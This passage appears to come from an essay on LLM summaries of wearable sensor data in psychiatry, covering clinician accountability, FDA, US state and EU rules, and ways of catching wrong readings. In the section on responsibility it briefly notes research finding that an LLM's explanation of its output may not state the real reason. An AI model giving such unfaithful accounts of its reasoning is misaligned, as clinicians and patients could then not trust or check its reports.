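The premise also applies to what clinicians write. A reader of the handwritten note "Patient appears withdrawn" can't tell from it that the psychiatrist was tired, or that Ruth was in pain. If hidden errors are a reason to check machines, they are also a reason to check people, and a sensor record showing that Ruth went out every day could be a good check on that note. So this premise supports comparing independent sources of evidence more than it supports giving either source final authority.

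### Who answers for the decision

Suppose a psychiatrist increases Ruth's antidepressant because of the summary and she has a bad reaction, or a hospital detains patient B because a system inferred mania. Ruth and B would want to know why, and to speak to someone with the power to change the decision.

An LLM can answer questions about its output, often more patiently than a doctor, but research by Turpin and colleagues suggests that its answer may not give the real reason for the output. People also invent reasons after the fact, so this is a difference of degree. A clearer difference is that a psychiatrist can lose their job or licence, which gives them a reason to take care. They can also apologise sincerely to Ruth.

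Treatment decisions also require more than an accurate reading of the patient's mood. Even if Ruth's depression is getting worse, whether to raise the dose depends partly on which side effects she would accept for which benefits. She has to be part of that decision, and someone has to explain the options and take her answer seriously.

The main objection to this premise is that a clinician with final authority may take the blame without having control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame as the nearest person, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which the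 operators had limited control over the automation or limited information about it.

Ben Green takes the objection further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the required oversight. He argues that such policies can do harm because they make a flawed tool look safe and let its makers and buyers avoid responsibility. He proposes requiring an institution first to justify using the algorithm at all, and then to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

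If Omar approves a false summary about Ruth, his signature will be on the record, even though the clinic gave him 40 paragraphs and no way to check them. This puts him in a crumple zone, where he could be blamed for errors he had little power to prevent. It would be fairer to hold the clinic responsible for the workload and the developer responsible for the wording.

So the premise shows that someone must answer for a decision, but not that it must always be the clinician. A laboratory analyser can already report a blood lithium level without a doctor's approval, and the hospital answers for the machine's maintenance. An institution could take responsibility for descriptions of sleep in the same way. Detention is different, because B should be able to give their side to a person who can still decide not to detain them. Compensation from the hospital afterwards would be a poor substitute.

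### When there is no clinician to ask

Waiting for a clinician can also do harm. Suppose software detects B's four short nights on a Saturday, and B's next appointment is three weeks away. If nothing may happen without a psychiatrist's approval, B may hear from nobody until it is too late to prevent an episode. A German mental health professional quoted by Rogan and colleagues said, "We cannot be everywhere, and the number of mental health professionals is too low."

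How much a system should do on its own depends on how bad a mistake would be and how easily someone could undo it. The system could reasonably message B to ask how they are, or ask a nurse to call. Suppose one alert in four is right and each call takes ten minutes. The nurse spends 40 minutes on calls for each patient who needs help, and three others get an unnecessary call. Starting an antipsychotic for all four would be much worse. Xu and colleagues made a similar distinction in running their study, which combined automated alerts for suicidality with continuous clinical oversight.

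A shortage of clinicians doesn't justify as much automation as it might seem to. False alarms take up the time of the few staff available. The places with the fewest clinicians may also lack the technology. A participant in an Indian study that Rogan and colleagues reviewed said that most hospitals there had no internet access. And a clinic that uses automation because it can't find a psychiatrist may eventually stop looking for one.

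Still, a patient who would otherwise get no care is a counterexample to the view that a clinician must approve everything. For that patient, the system should be compared with no care. Someone can remain accountable by deciding in advance what the system may do alone and by checking how its decisions turn out.

### If the narrative is right 95% of the time and the clinician 80%

Suppose narratives became much better than they are now. In 100 cases, a narrative correctly states whether a patient's depression has worsened 95 times, and a clinician judging independently is right 80 times. Suppose too that their mistakes are unrelated. The cases would divide up like this:

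| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative right | 76 | 19 |
| Narrative wrong | 4 | 1 |

The clinician and the narrative disagree in 23 cases, and the narrative is right in 19 of them. A clinician who always went with their own view would correct 4 mistakes and introduce 19, so the final accuracy would be 80%. On accuracy alone, this clinician should not have the last word on the assessment.

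The answer changes if the clinician can tell which five readings are wrong. They could then reverse those five, accept the other 95, and be right every time. Nobody could do this perfectly, but with only two possible answers, overruling the narrative improves accuracy as long as more than half of the reversals are right. A clinician who catches four of the five errors can wrongly reverse up to three correct readings and still be more accurate than the narrative.

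That is a demanding standard, because there are 19 correct readings for every wrong one. A vague feeling that the summary doesn't fit would probably not meet it. Knowing about a sprained ankle might, since the clinician would then be using a fact that the narrative didn't take into account. This suggests a rule for an accurate system: overrule its assessment if you can name such a fact, and otherwise be slow to do so. (For today's systems, with accuracy closer to OAK-Mind's, it would be far too deferential.)

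The system could also help find the five errors. Bokov and colleagues cite work by Vazhentsev and colleagues on medical systems that abstain when they are uncertain, which can make their remaining diagnoses more reliable. Suppose the system passes its ten least certain cases to the clinician, and these include four of its five errors. It would be right in 89 of the 90 cases it keeps. If the clinician is right in 8 of the 10, the total is 97, better than either could do alone. But cases that are hard for the system may also be hard for the clinician. If the clinician gets only 6 of the 10 right, the total is 95, the same as the system would get alone.

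All of this assumes that someone knows the 95% and 80% figures, which would be hard to establish in psychiatry. If researchers use the clinician's diagnosis as the correct answer, the clinician scores 100% by definition. If they use a questionnaire, they mark a clinician wrong for rightly seeing that a patient is hiding something. They would need a better reference, such as the judgment of a panel of experts with access to the patient's later history.

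If the five wrong narratives included a missed manic episode, while the clinician's 20 errors were mostly needless questions, the clinician could be the safer judge despite being less accurate.

### Which premises depend on today's systems

The premise about hidden errors depends more than the others on how today's systems work. It would be weaker if systems linked their claims to evidence, gave well-calibrated probabilities and abstained when confidence was low, although errors caused by missing facts would remain.

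The premise about context depends partly on the limits of current systems. As long as sensors can't show why Ruth stayed at home, someone will have to find out. At present that is usually her psychiatrist, but a system that could interview her well might take over some of this work. Given the trials comparing AI with doctors, it is already unwise to claim that clinicians are better than AI at weighing facts once they have them.

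The evidence will probably remain indirect even after many improvements, because more accurate inferences about guilt are still inferences. This would matter less if the inferences proved reliable in patients over many years. At some point, a psychiatrist who ignored them would be making the same mistake as the clinicians in Meehl's studies.

Even if a system were never wrong about the facts, a person would still need to be responsible. This need is strongest for detention and medication, where the patient's wishes matter and mistakes are hard to undo, and weak for a figure such as average sleep. But it supports the clinician's authority only when the clinician's position is more like Lena's than Omar's.

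## What law and professional rules require

A hypothetical tool takes two weeks of data from Ruth's watch and phone, infers whether her depressive symptoms have changed, and writes a paragraph for her psychiatrist to read before the appointment. Like the one quoted earlier, the paragraph ends by suggesting "social withdrawal and worsening depressive symptoms". Whether a clinic may use this tool depends on the country and, in Illinois, on the profession of the person reading the paragraph.

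### When software escapes regulation as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software intended for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016 Congress made an exception for some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the software must meet four criteria:

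1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or "a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system".
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

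*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance the FDA issued on 29 January, explains how the agency currently interprets these criteria. It isn't binding, but developers can use it to predict which products the agency will regulate.

The first criterion is the hardest for sensor software to meet. The FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, and accepts that there is a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling. Its examples suggest roughly where the line falls:

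| What the software analyses | Is it a pattern? |
|---|---|
| Glucose readings every 30 minutes | Yes |
| Heart rate and blood oxygen every hour | Yes |
| Daily heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure from a wearable, to predict hospitalisation for heart failure | Apparently not, though the software is a device for other reasons |
| Average steps per day, to suggest follow-up for a patient with chronic lung disease | No |

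A tool like LENS, which can take in a heart rate every ten seconds, would clearly fail. A tool that receives one value per day, as OAK-Mind does, has a better case, although the FDA might object if the tool calculated those values from the continuous stream itself. Developers therefore have a reason to discard detail, because a tool that received only patient B's fortnightly average would have a stronger case than one that could detect the four short nights.

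Under the second criterion, the FDA accepts information as medical if "well-understood and accepted sources" support its relevance to patient care. Sleep data would probably qualify, but phone unlocks might not, because they track depression weakly and inconsistently. In one of the FDA's examples, software that predicts cardiovascular risk becomes a device when it also uses genetic data with no established relevance.

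To meet the third criterion, the software may offer options but not a specific diagnostic output or directive. If only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. This allowance wouldn't help much with Ruth, because an injury could explain her fortnight as well as depression could. A list of next steps, such as asking what kept her at home or repeating the PHQ-9, would fit the criterion better than a statement that she is getting worse.

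### What independent review means to the FDA

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the input data, how they developed and validated the algorithm, and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also show the clinician what is unknown about the individual patient, including missing or corrupted data. The agency expects this information in plain language, however complex or proprietary the software is.

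In the lung disease example, the clinician sees the patient's average steps over time beside those of similar patients, with a description of how the software collected and analysed the data. The software also flags days without data and high variability between days. Similar warnings in a sleep summary would have alerted a clinician to patient C's six missing nights and given some sign of patient B's short nights.

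Ruth's paragraph has none of this. In an FDA example from psychiatry, a program ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It identifies its users, patients and input data, but still fails the fourth criterion because the clinician can't read the full studies or see which of them best match the patient.

One reason the agency gives for its approach is automation bias, which can lead to errors of commission and omission. It considers the bias worse when decisions are urgent, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion. Software that warns that a patient may harm themselves tonight would therefore be a device, even if it fully explained the warning.

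On this reading, the hypothetical tool is probably a device. Its developer could still sell it legally, but would have to comply with the device rules, which may include getting the FDA's authorisation first. Independent review is a condition only for exemption from those rules, so the FDA could authorise software whose reasoning no psychiatrist can follow if the evidence for its safety and effectiveness were good enough.

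### The wellness exemption

A watch maker can often avoid device regulation another way. Section 520(o)(1)(B) excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, also sets out a policy of not enforcing device rules for other low-risk wellness products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the new version somewhat expands the range of products that may qualify.

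This exemption depends on the product's purpose, not on whether a clinician can review its reasoning. One of the FDA's examples is an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety". Wearables that qualify may show trends, baselines and summaries over time. They may also suggest seeing a professional, provided they don't name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

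So an app could show Ruth that she slept 70 minutes less than usual. If it reported to her psychiatrist that her depression was worsening, it would be monitoring a disease and would lose the wellness exemption. The FDA states that qualifying as a wellness product doesn't show that a product is safe or effective. A clinic that feeds a wellness watch's sleep estimates into the hypothetical tool therefore can't assume that anyone has validated those estimates for psychiatry.

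These rules may change for LLMs. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper's framework considers how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The hypothetical tool would presumably rank low on independence, since a psychiatrist reads its output, but higher on consequences if it reported on suicidal thoughts. The agency received hundreds of comments, Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, but a discussion paper doesn't create new duties.

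### Illinois: a ban that clinician review does not lift

States regulate the professionals who use the tool. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* became law in August 2025, mainly in response to AI systems that offer therapy. But it also restricts what licensed professionals may do with AI behind the scenes. They may not allow it to:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
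- interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication;
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans "without review and approval by the licensed professional";
- "detect emotions or mental states".

Only the item on recommendations and treatment plans has an exception for professional review. A clinical psychologist in Illinois could therefore let AI draft a treatment plan for Ruth and approve it, but apparently couldn't let AI infer that she was depressed, however carefully they checked the inference. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

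A developer could make two arguments for the tool, but both seem weak. The first is that the act doesn't define "detect", so an uncertain inference from step counts may not be detection. But most detection is uncertain, and the tool's purpose is to inform the psychologist about Ruth's mental state. The second is that the act lets professionals use AI, subject to their review, for "supplementary support", which includes "analyzing anonymized data to track client progress or identify trends". But a summary that the psychologist reads as Ruth's is hardly anonymous, even if the software company never learns her name.

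The tool would be easier to justify legally if it only described behaviour. Supplementary support also includes preparing client records, and "Ruth averaged 6 hours 10 minutes over 12 recorded nights" does not describe her mental state, which the psychologist could then infer.

The act's restrictions on licensed professionals don't seem to apply to Ruth's psychiatrist. The last category in its definition of a licensed professional is any other professional authorised to provide therapy "except for a physician", and psychiatrists are physicians. The restrictions do apply to a clinical psychologist, a social worker or an advanced practice psychiatric nurse in the same clinic who reads the same paragraph.

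The drafting leaves some doubt about this. Another provision allows only licensed professionals, as the act defines them, to conduct therapy services offered to the public. Read literally, it would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which legislators can't have intended. They more likely meant to leave physicians to the separate laws on medical practice. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR), which enforces the act, describes it more broadly in *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), as prohibiting "anyone" from using AI for therapeutic decision-making. The wording of the act should count for more than a news release, but a clinic would be wise to get legal advice before relying on the exclusion.

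The act's written consent rule wouldn't protect Ruth. It covers AI used for supplementary support when a therapy session is recorded or transcribed, and her watch records her sleep, not her therapy sessions.

### Where other states differ

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Their rules for professionals differ, and Colorado is the most useful comparison for this tool.

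An early version of the bill published by the Colorado General Assembly would also have barred regulated professionals from using AI to detect emotions or mental states. Legislators seem to have dropped that restriction, since the General Assembly's official summary of the final act, *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), lists only those on therapeutic communication and unreviewed treatment plans. If so, a psychologist in Denver could use the tool under this act as long as they reviewed its recommendations. The law took effect on 12 August 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

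Vermont's Act 156 (Vermont Legislature, 2026) narrowly defines a "therapeutic decision" as the final clinical determination on diagnosis or on choosing, changing or ending treatment. An AI-written summary that a psychiatrist reads before deciding would not count as one. A longer print of the bill (Vermont Legislature, 2026) includes physicians among mental health professionals and describes a duty to review, approve and "remain legally accountable for" any use of AI.

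Maine's law, in effect since July 2026, allows professionals to use AI for support tasks but makes them fully responsible for the AI's output and use of data, according to the law firm Orrick. Illinois has a similar condition, in addition to its ban on using AI to detect mental states.

### Is the tool high-risk in the European Union?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The tool could fall into this class in two ways.

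AI software that summarizes sensor data is most likely to count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act if it is a medical device. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. Article 6 of the AI Act makes an AI system high-risk if it is a medical device that needs such an assessment. A psychiatrist's approval of each summary wouldn't change this classification.

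The tool might also count as an emotion recognition system, which the Act lists separately as high-risk. The definition covers AI that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data on a person's physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Act's preamble lists sadness as an emotion and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Inferring low mood from Ruth's pulse could fit this definition. It is less clear whether depression, as an illness, counts as an emotion, or whether a record of the hours she spends at home counts as biometric data.

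When the EU AI Act's high-risk duties begin depends on why a tool is classed as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A psychiatrist in Berlin who reads an AI summary today therefore can't yet rely on the Act's oversight rules, although the medical device rules already apply. Tools on the market before the relevant date will generally be exempt from the new duties unless their developers significantly change the design.

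The classification could also change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the EU AI Act under which most high-risk duties wouldn't apply to them directly.

### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

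- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The Act singles out automation bias as a concern for systems that inform human decisions, as the hypothetical tool does. Under Article 26, a clinic that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in it.

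Under these rules, a reject button beneath Ruth's paragraph would probably not be enough. Her psychiatrist couldn't interpret "worsening depressive symptoms" correctly without knowing how often the tool is right, or notice a malfunction without access to the nightly values. But for automation bias, the rules only require developers to make it possible for clinicians to be aware of it. A developer might try to do this with an on-screen warning or a training course, but the physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training and flawed advice still lowered their scores.

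Under European data protection law, a clinician's signature may also not be enough to show that a person made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The case was about loans, but a similar argument could apply to a clinic that almost always follows the tool's output.

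### What professional bodies expect

Professional associations mostly place responsibility on the clinician. The American Psychiatric Association advises psychiatrists to actively oversee AI decision support and to treat it as an aid to their decisions, not a replacement. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025) similarly says that psychologists remain responsible for final decisions and shouldn't accept AI recommendations uncritically.

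Standard 9.09 of the ethics code for psychologists, written long before LLMs, makes them responsible for interpreting assessments even when they use an automated service, and requires them to choose such services based on evidence of validity. Standard 9.01 normally requires an adequate examination before a psychologist gives an opinion on someone's psychological characteristics. If an examination isn't practical or necessary, the psychologist must explain the opinion's limits.

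The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline US physicians, issued recommendations on AI in 2024. The Federation advises physicians who follow AI advice to be ready to give a reason, and those who depart from it to document their reason and be prepared to defend it if the patient comes to harm. This is sensible for a treatment decision, but if a clinic applied it to every sentence in a sensor summary, disagreeing would take more work than agreeing, as it does for Omar.

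The American Medical Association's AI principles (2023) say that liability should fall on those best placed to know a system's risks and avert them. They also say that an organisation that mandates an AI tool should be liable if the mandate prevents clinicians from reducing the risk.

If Ruth's psychiatrist raised her dose because of the summary and Ruth sued in the United States, a court would generally ask whether a reasonably careful psychiatrist would have done the same. None of these documents would determine the outcome. The psychiatrist would find it hard to defend not asking Ruth why she had stayed at home, whatever was in the summary. Ruth might also have a claim against the clinic or the developer.

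A revised EU Product Liability Directive will soon make it easier to bring a claim against the developer. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

### A signature or the means to disagree

Suppose a psychologist works under Omar's conditions, approving 40 summaries at the end of a shift without access to the data or the patients. Whether this would satisfy the rules depends on what each one asks for:

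| Rule | What it asks for | Would this approval be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, on treatment plans | Review and approval | Perhaps, because the act doesn't define review |
| Maine | Full responsibility for the AI's outputs | Probably |
| FDA's fourth criterion | Software intended to let the professional review its basis | The test is of the software, not of the shift |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Ability to interpret and override, with training, authority and support | Probably not, once the duties apply |
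| Psychologists' ethics code | An adequate examination, or an explanation of the opinion's limits | No |

The rules in Illinois and Maine mainly require a clinician's signature. This gives a patient who wants an answer someone to hold responsible, but the clinic doesn't have to give the clinician more than a one-paragraph summary to read. The clinician's position is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a person is blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over.

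To meet the FDA's criterion, software must give clinicians some of what they need to disagree with a recommendation, chiefly information about the data and the algorithm. The agency also expects the intended user to have enough time and training to assess its basis. But it judges the software by the use the developer intends, so software designed for someone with Lena's half-hour appointment can still meet the criterion if a clinic gives it to Omar.

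The AI Act comes closest to requiring that clinicians be able to disagree with a summary in practice, because it gives duties to both the developer and the clinic. But it doesn't limit how many summaries a clinician reviews per hour or require the person overseeing the tool to speak to the patient. Without speaking to Ruth, Omar could have the training, the nightly values and a one-click reject button and still not know about her ankle.

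## Review practices that can catch a wrong reading

Reviewing a summary means checking it in a way that could change what happens next. The clinician might correct the text, ask the patient a new question or drop a planned treatment. Omar's approvals mostly don't count as review, because he would sign a false summary as readily as a true one.

Before adding a review step, a clinic can name a specific error and ask how the step would catch it. For example, software can catch a wrong average before anyone reads the summary, but someone has to talk to Ruth to learn about her ankle.

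### Checks that software can run first

Wrong figures are the easiest error to catch. A program can pick out every number in a draft, recalculate it from the stored readings, and hold back any sentence where the two differ. This takes none of the clinician's time, though the developer has to link each number to a measure and a range of dates. The program must start from the readings as the device recorded them, or it will repeat earlier errors, such as missing nights stored as zeros.

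Every average should also come with the number of days it is based on, such as "7.0 hours, 8 of 14 nights recorded". This adds only a few words. The case for it rests on simple arithmetic, and a busy clinician may still overlook the missing nights or not know how to interpret them.

The clinic can find unstable claims by having the model write each summary five times and showing the clinician only the points on which the versions differ. This takes about five times as much computing. It also misses any mistake that all five versions share, which is less likely to happen if the versions come from different companies' models.

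The sensor-swap test that Xu and colleagues ran on LENS checks a whole system instead of one summary. A clinic could run a version of it before buying a system and after each major update. For each of 30 patients who agree to take part, the system writes one narrative from the patient's own data and one from someone else's. Staff who know the patients then try to pick the narrative based on the patient's own data from each unlabelled pair. Staff who guessed would get about 15 right, and would get 20 or more right only about 5% of the time. The test takes an hour at two minutes a pair. A second round should compare narratives from two different fortnights of the same patient's data.

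### How MIND links its text to data

MIND, a dashboard for mental health clinicians, has some checks against wrong readings built in. Zou and colleagues designed it over two months with five experts in psychiatry and psychology. One expert said that clinicians often have only about five minutes to review a patient before a session. The experts wanted short text without diagnostic wording, and they wanted each AI-generated statement linked to the raw data so that clinicians could challenge it.

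Each card on the main screen has a short statement about the patient and icons for its sources (clinical notes, session transcripts, questionnaire scores or sensor data). A button on the card opens a panel with the supporting facts. The panel shows each numerical fact in its own chart and highlights the relevant passages in notes and transcripts.

The software produces the statements in five steps:

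1. An LLM reads the notes and transcript from the last session and writes questions that the clinician might want answered. Another decides which data could answer them.
2. Fixed statistical tests look for trends, outliers and changes since the last session. LLMs look for extreme values and differences between dates, using a script to fetch the numbers so that they are less likely to invent them.
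3. Templates turn each result into a sentence, for example that average sleep fell from one figure to another between two periods.
4. An LLM combines these facts into statements of fewer than 15 words and lists the facts behind each one.
5. Other LLMs select some of the statements and reword both the statements and the facts.

Most of the figures therefore come from code, but an LLM still groups the facts and puts them into words. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that errors can enter at both steps and offer the panel as a safeguard.

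Some of the statistical tests can handle missing data. For others, the software fills a gap by drawing a straight line between the values on either side. If patient C's six missing nights fell in the middle of the fortnight, the software would fill them all with 7.0 hours. But the charts keep the gaps, so a clinician who opens the panel can see them.

Two of the experts checked batches of output before the evaluation. One objected to the sentence "Sleep disturbances co-occur with high negative affect and digital rumination" and asked for more descriptive wording. The team then changed the instructions to favour statements about bedtimes, waking and total sleep.

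### What the MIND study tested

Sixteen licensed clinicians each reviewed two simulated patients, with six minutes for each. They used MIND for one and a comparison dashboard called FACT for the other. FACT contained the same data but put each of the four sources on its own tab. The researchers built the patients from GLOBEM students' sensor data and questionnaires, combined with mock therapy sessions. Clinicians then rated both dashboards from 1 to 7:

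| Quality rated | MIND | FACT | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals hidden insights | 5.75 | 3.93 | Yes |
| Supports clinical decisions | 5.68 | 4.62 | Yes |
| Saves time | 6.25 | 4.69 | Yes |
| Clinically relevant | 6.13 | 6.13 | No |
| Trustworthy | 5.93 | 5.87 | No |

All 16 participants preferred MIND, though it didn't significantly reduce their reported workload. Several said being able to open the panel made them more confident in the system. One said they would generally trust the AI "as long as I can check the raw data myself". Another said, "I trust AI fully." Zou and colleagues report that most participants checked the data before making a judgement, but some were inclined to "overtrust" the system after a few good statements.

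Clinicians liked MIND, but these results don't show that it helps anyone catch an error, because the researchers planted no errors and told participants that nobody would grade their reviews. The participants already had favourable views of AI, and all the simulated patients had depression. MIND also doesn't indicate how uncertain its statements are, though Zou and colleagues list this as future work.

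The links are also limited because they only lead from a statement to its facts. MIND writes at least 15 exploratory statements about the patient and keeps four to six of them. If it dropped the one about patient B's four short nights, the clinician would have no card about them to open, though another card about B's sleep might still lead to a chart where the four nights are obvious.

### When a link makes a wrong claim more convincing

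Links may also do harm. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians were much less likely to resist a wrong answer from CORA when a citation seemed to support it. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When physicians preferred an AI model's visible reasoning, they ranked its final answer as the one they would most rely on in 58% of cases. The study counted 49 cases in which physicians trusted a wrong answer and only 5 in which they distrusted a right one.

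But removing the links would remove useful information. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters thought a citation supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. Whether a link helps seems to depend on how easily a reader can use it to settle the question. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

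Links to sensor readings work well for checking figures. A link from "averaged seven hours" to 14 nightly values lets a psychiatrist check the claim in seconds. A link from "worsening depression" to the same values looks just as reliable but can't confirm the interpretation, because an injury could also produce those values. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing designs that indicate whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject. In a sensor summary, the link under "worsening depression" could be labeled "These readings also fit injury or illness".

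Clinicians can guard against a wrong reading by deciding what evidence a claim in the summary needs before they open the link to its source data. "Mood stable", for example, would need the patient's own mood ratings on most days. If the link leads only to step counts, the data don't support the claim, even if the counts are steady.

### Forming a view before reading the summary

Ruth's psychiatrist could write one line before opening the summary, such as "Expect no change since last month; ask about work". Writing this first is meant to reduce anchoring on the summary. Research suggests that people who decide before seeing an AI's answer often defer to it less, but not that they are always more accurate.

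Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their minds afterwards, and when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording findings first didn't take longer overall.

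Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 laypeople in Spain judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. Each person judged three cases, and a supposed AI system was wrong about the last one. In that case, 66.2% of those who hadn't yet seen the AI's assessment judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. But when those who had judged without it then saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answer, only 43.2% were correct. The corresponding figure for people who saw the assessment from the start was 34.2%, not significantly lower. A psychiatrist could give up a first impression just as readily after reading an AI summary, which is a reason to write it down beforehand.

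When the AI was right, the order had the opposite effect. Of the people who saw its assessment first, 63.2% judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who made their own judgment first.

Trials with doctors haven't found a clear advantage for deciding before seeing the AI's opinion. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared the two orders among 70 US physicians working on written cases. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they decided first, a difference that wasn't significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The AI scored about 87% alone, so deferring to it usually helped. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), specialists who used AI from the start did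 about as well as those who decided first, and sometimes better.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that a doctor's answers could anchor the AI's. In the group that decided first, physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. Although the system had instructions to analyse the case independently, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A psychiatrist should therefore keep their first view where the system can't read it. This may be hard with a design like MIND, which uses the clinician's last notes to determine what to look for.

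The evidence closest to psychiatry is discouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric judgements of violence risk, in which three methods of making people think before accepting the AI's recommendation failed to reduce bias. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted AI triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. A psychiatrist who expects Ruth to be worse may therefore treat a matching summary as confirmation, even if both the expectation and the summary are wrong.

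Deciding first is most worthwhile for claims that are often wrong and that nobody will later correct, such as inferences about mood. There is no point in guessing a patient's average sleep before reading it. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues took only about a minute longer per case when they decided first, and writing one line about a familiar patient should take less time.

### A traffic light for doubtful advice

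*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning that appears next to the AI's advice. In this randomised trial, 72 physicians with training in AI each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

Only the trial's treatment group saw two extra cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, intended to set realistic expectations. The other was an accuracy rating for the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light. This rating was the average from three LLMs of different families. According to a copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah (2026), red meant a rating below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange a rating at or above it but under 100%, and green a rating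 of 100%.

The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning across all six cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points on those. The trial combined the two cues, so we can't tell whether the accuracy figure or the light had more effect.

This is encouraging, because the warning improved results among physicians who already had at least ten hours of training in using LLMs. But the warning might work less well on a sensor summary. The three rating models were able to compare a planted error with the facts in the written case. If they rated "worsening depression" for Ruth, they would have the same sensor data as the model that wrote it, and could make the same mistake. They would probably give "averaged seven hours" a green light for patient B because it is true, and the psychiatrist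 might then be less likely to check the individual nights.

The general accuracy figure also has to match the task. A score on medical exams would make a depression summary look far more reliable than it is. For OAK-Mind's judgements on depression in the GLOBEM students, the relevant figure would be 56%.

### Conflicting data and the patient's account

When a patient's sleep gets worse but their activity improves, a single overall verdict hides the conflict and can be wrong. One version of OAK-Mind gave a wrong verdict on a student with such mixed data. A safer summary would report sleep, movement, phone use and the patient's own ratings on separate lines, so the clinician can see where they conflict.

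If a summary gives each data source its own line, clinicians can see and question conflicts between sources. This makes the text longer, and clinicians may not like it. In the MIND study, they rated the integration of different data at 5.94 for MIND and 3.94 for FACT, which uses separate tabs. Putting the lines next to each other on one screen, without an overall verdict, might keep conflicts visible and still bring the data together.

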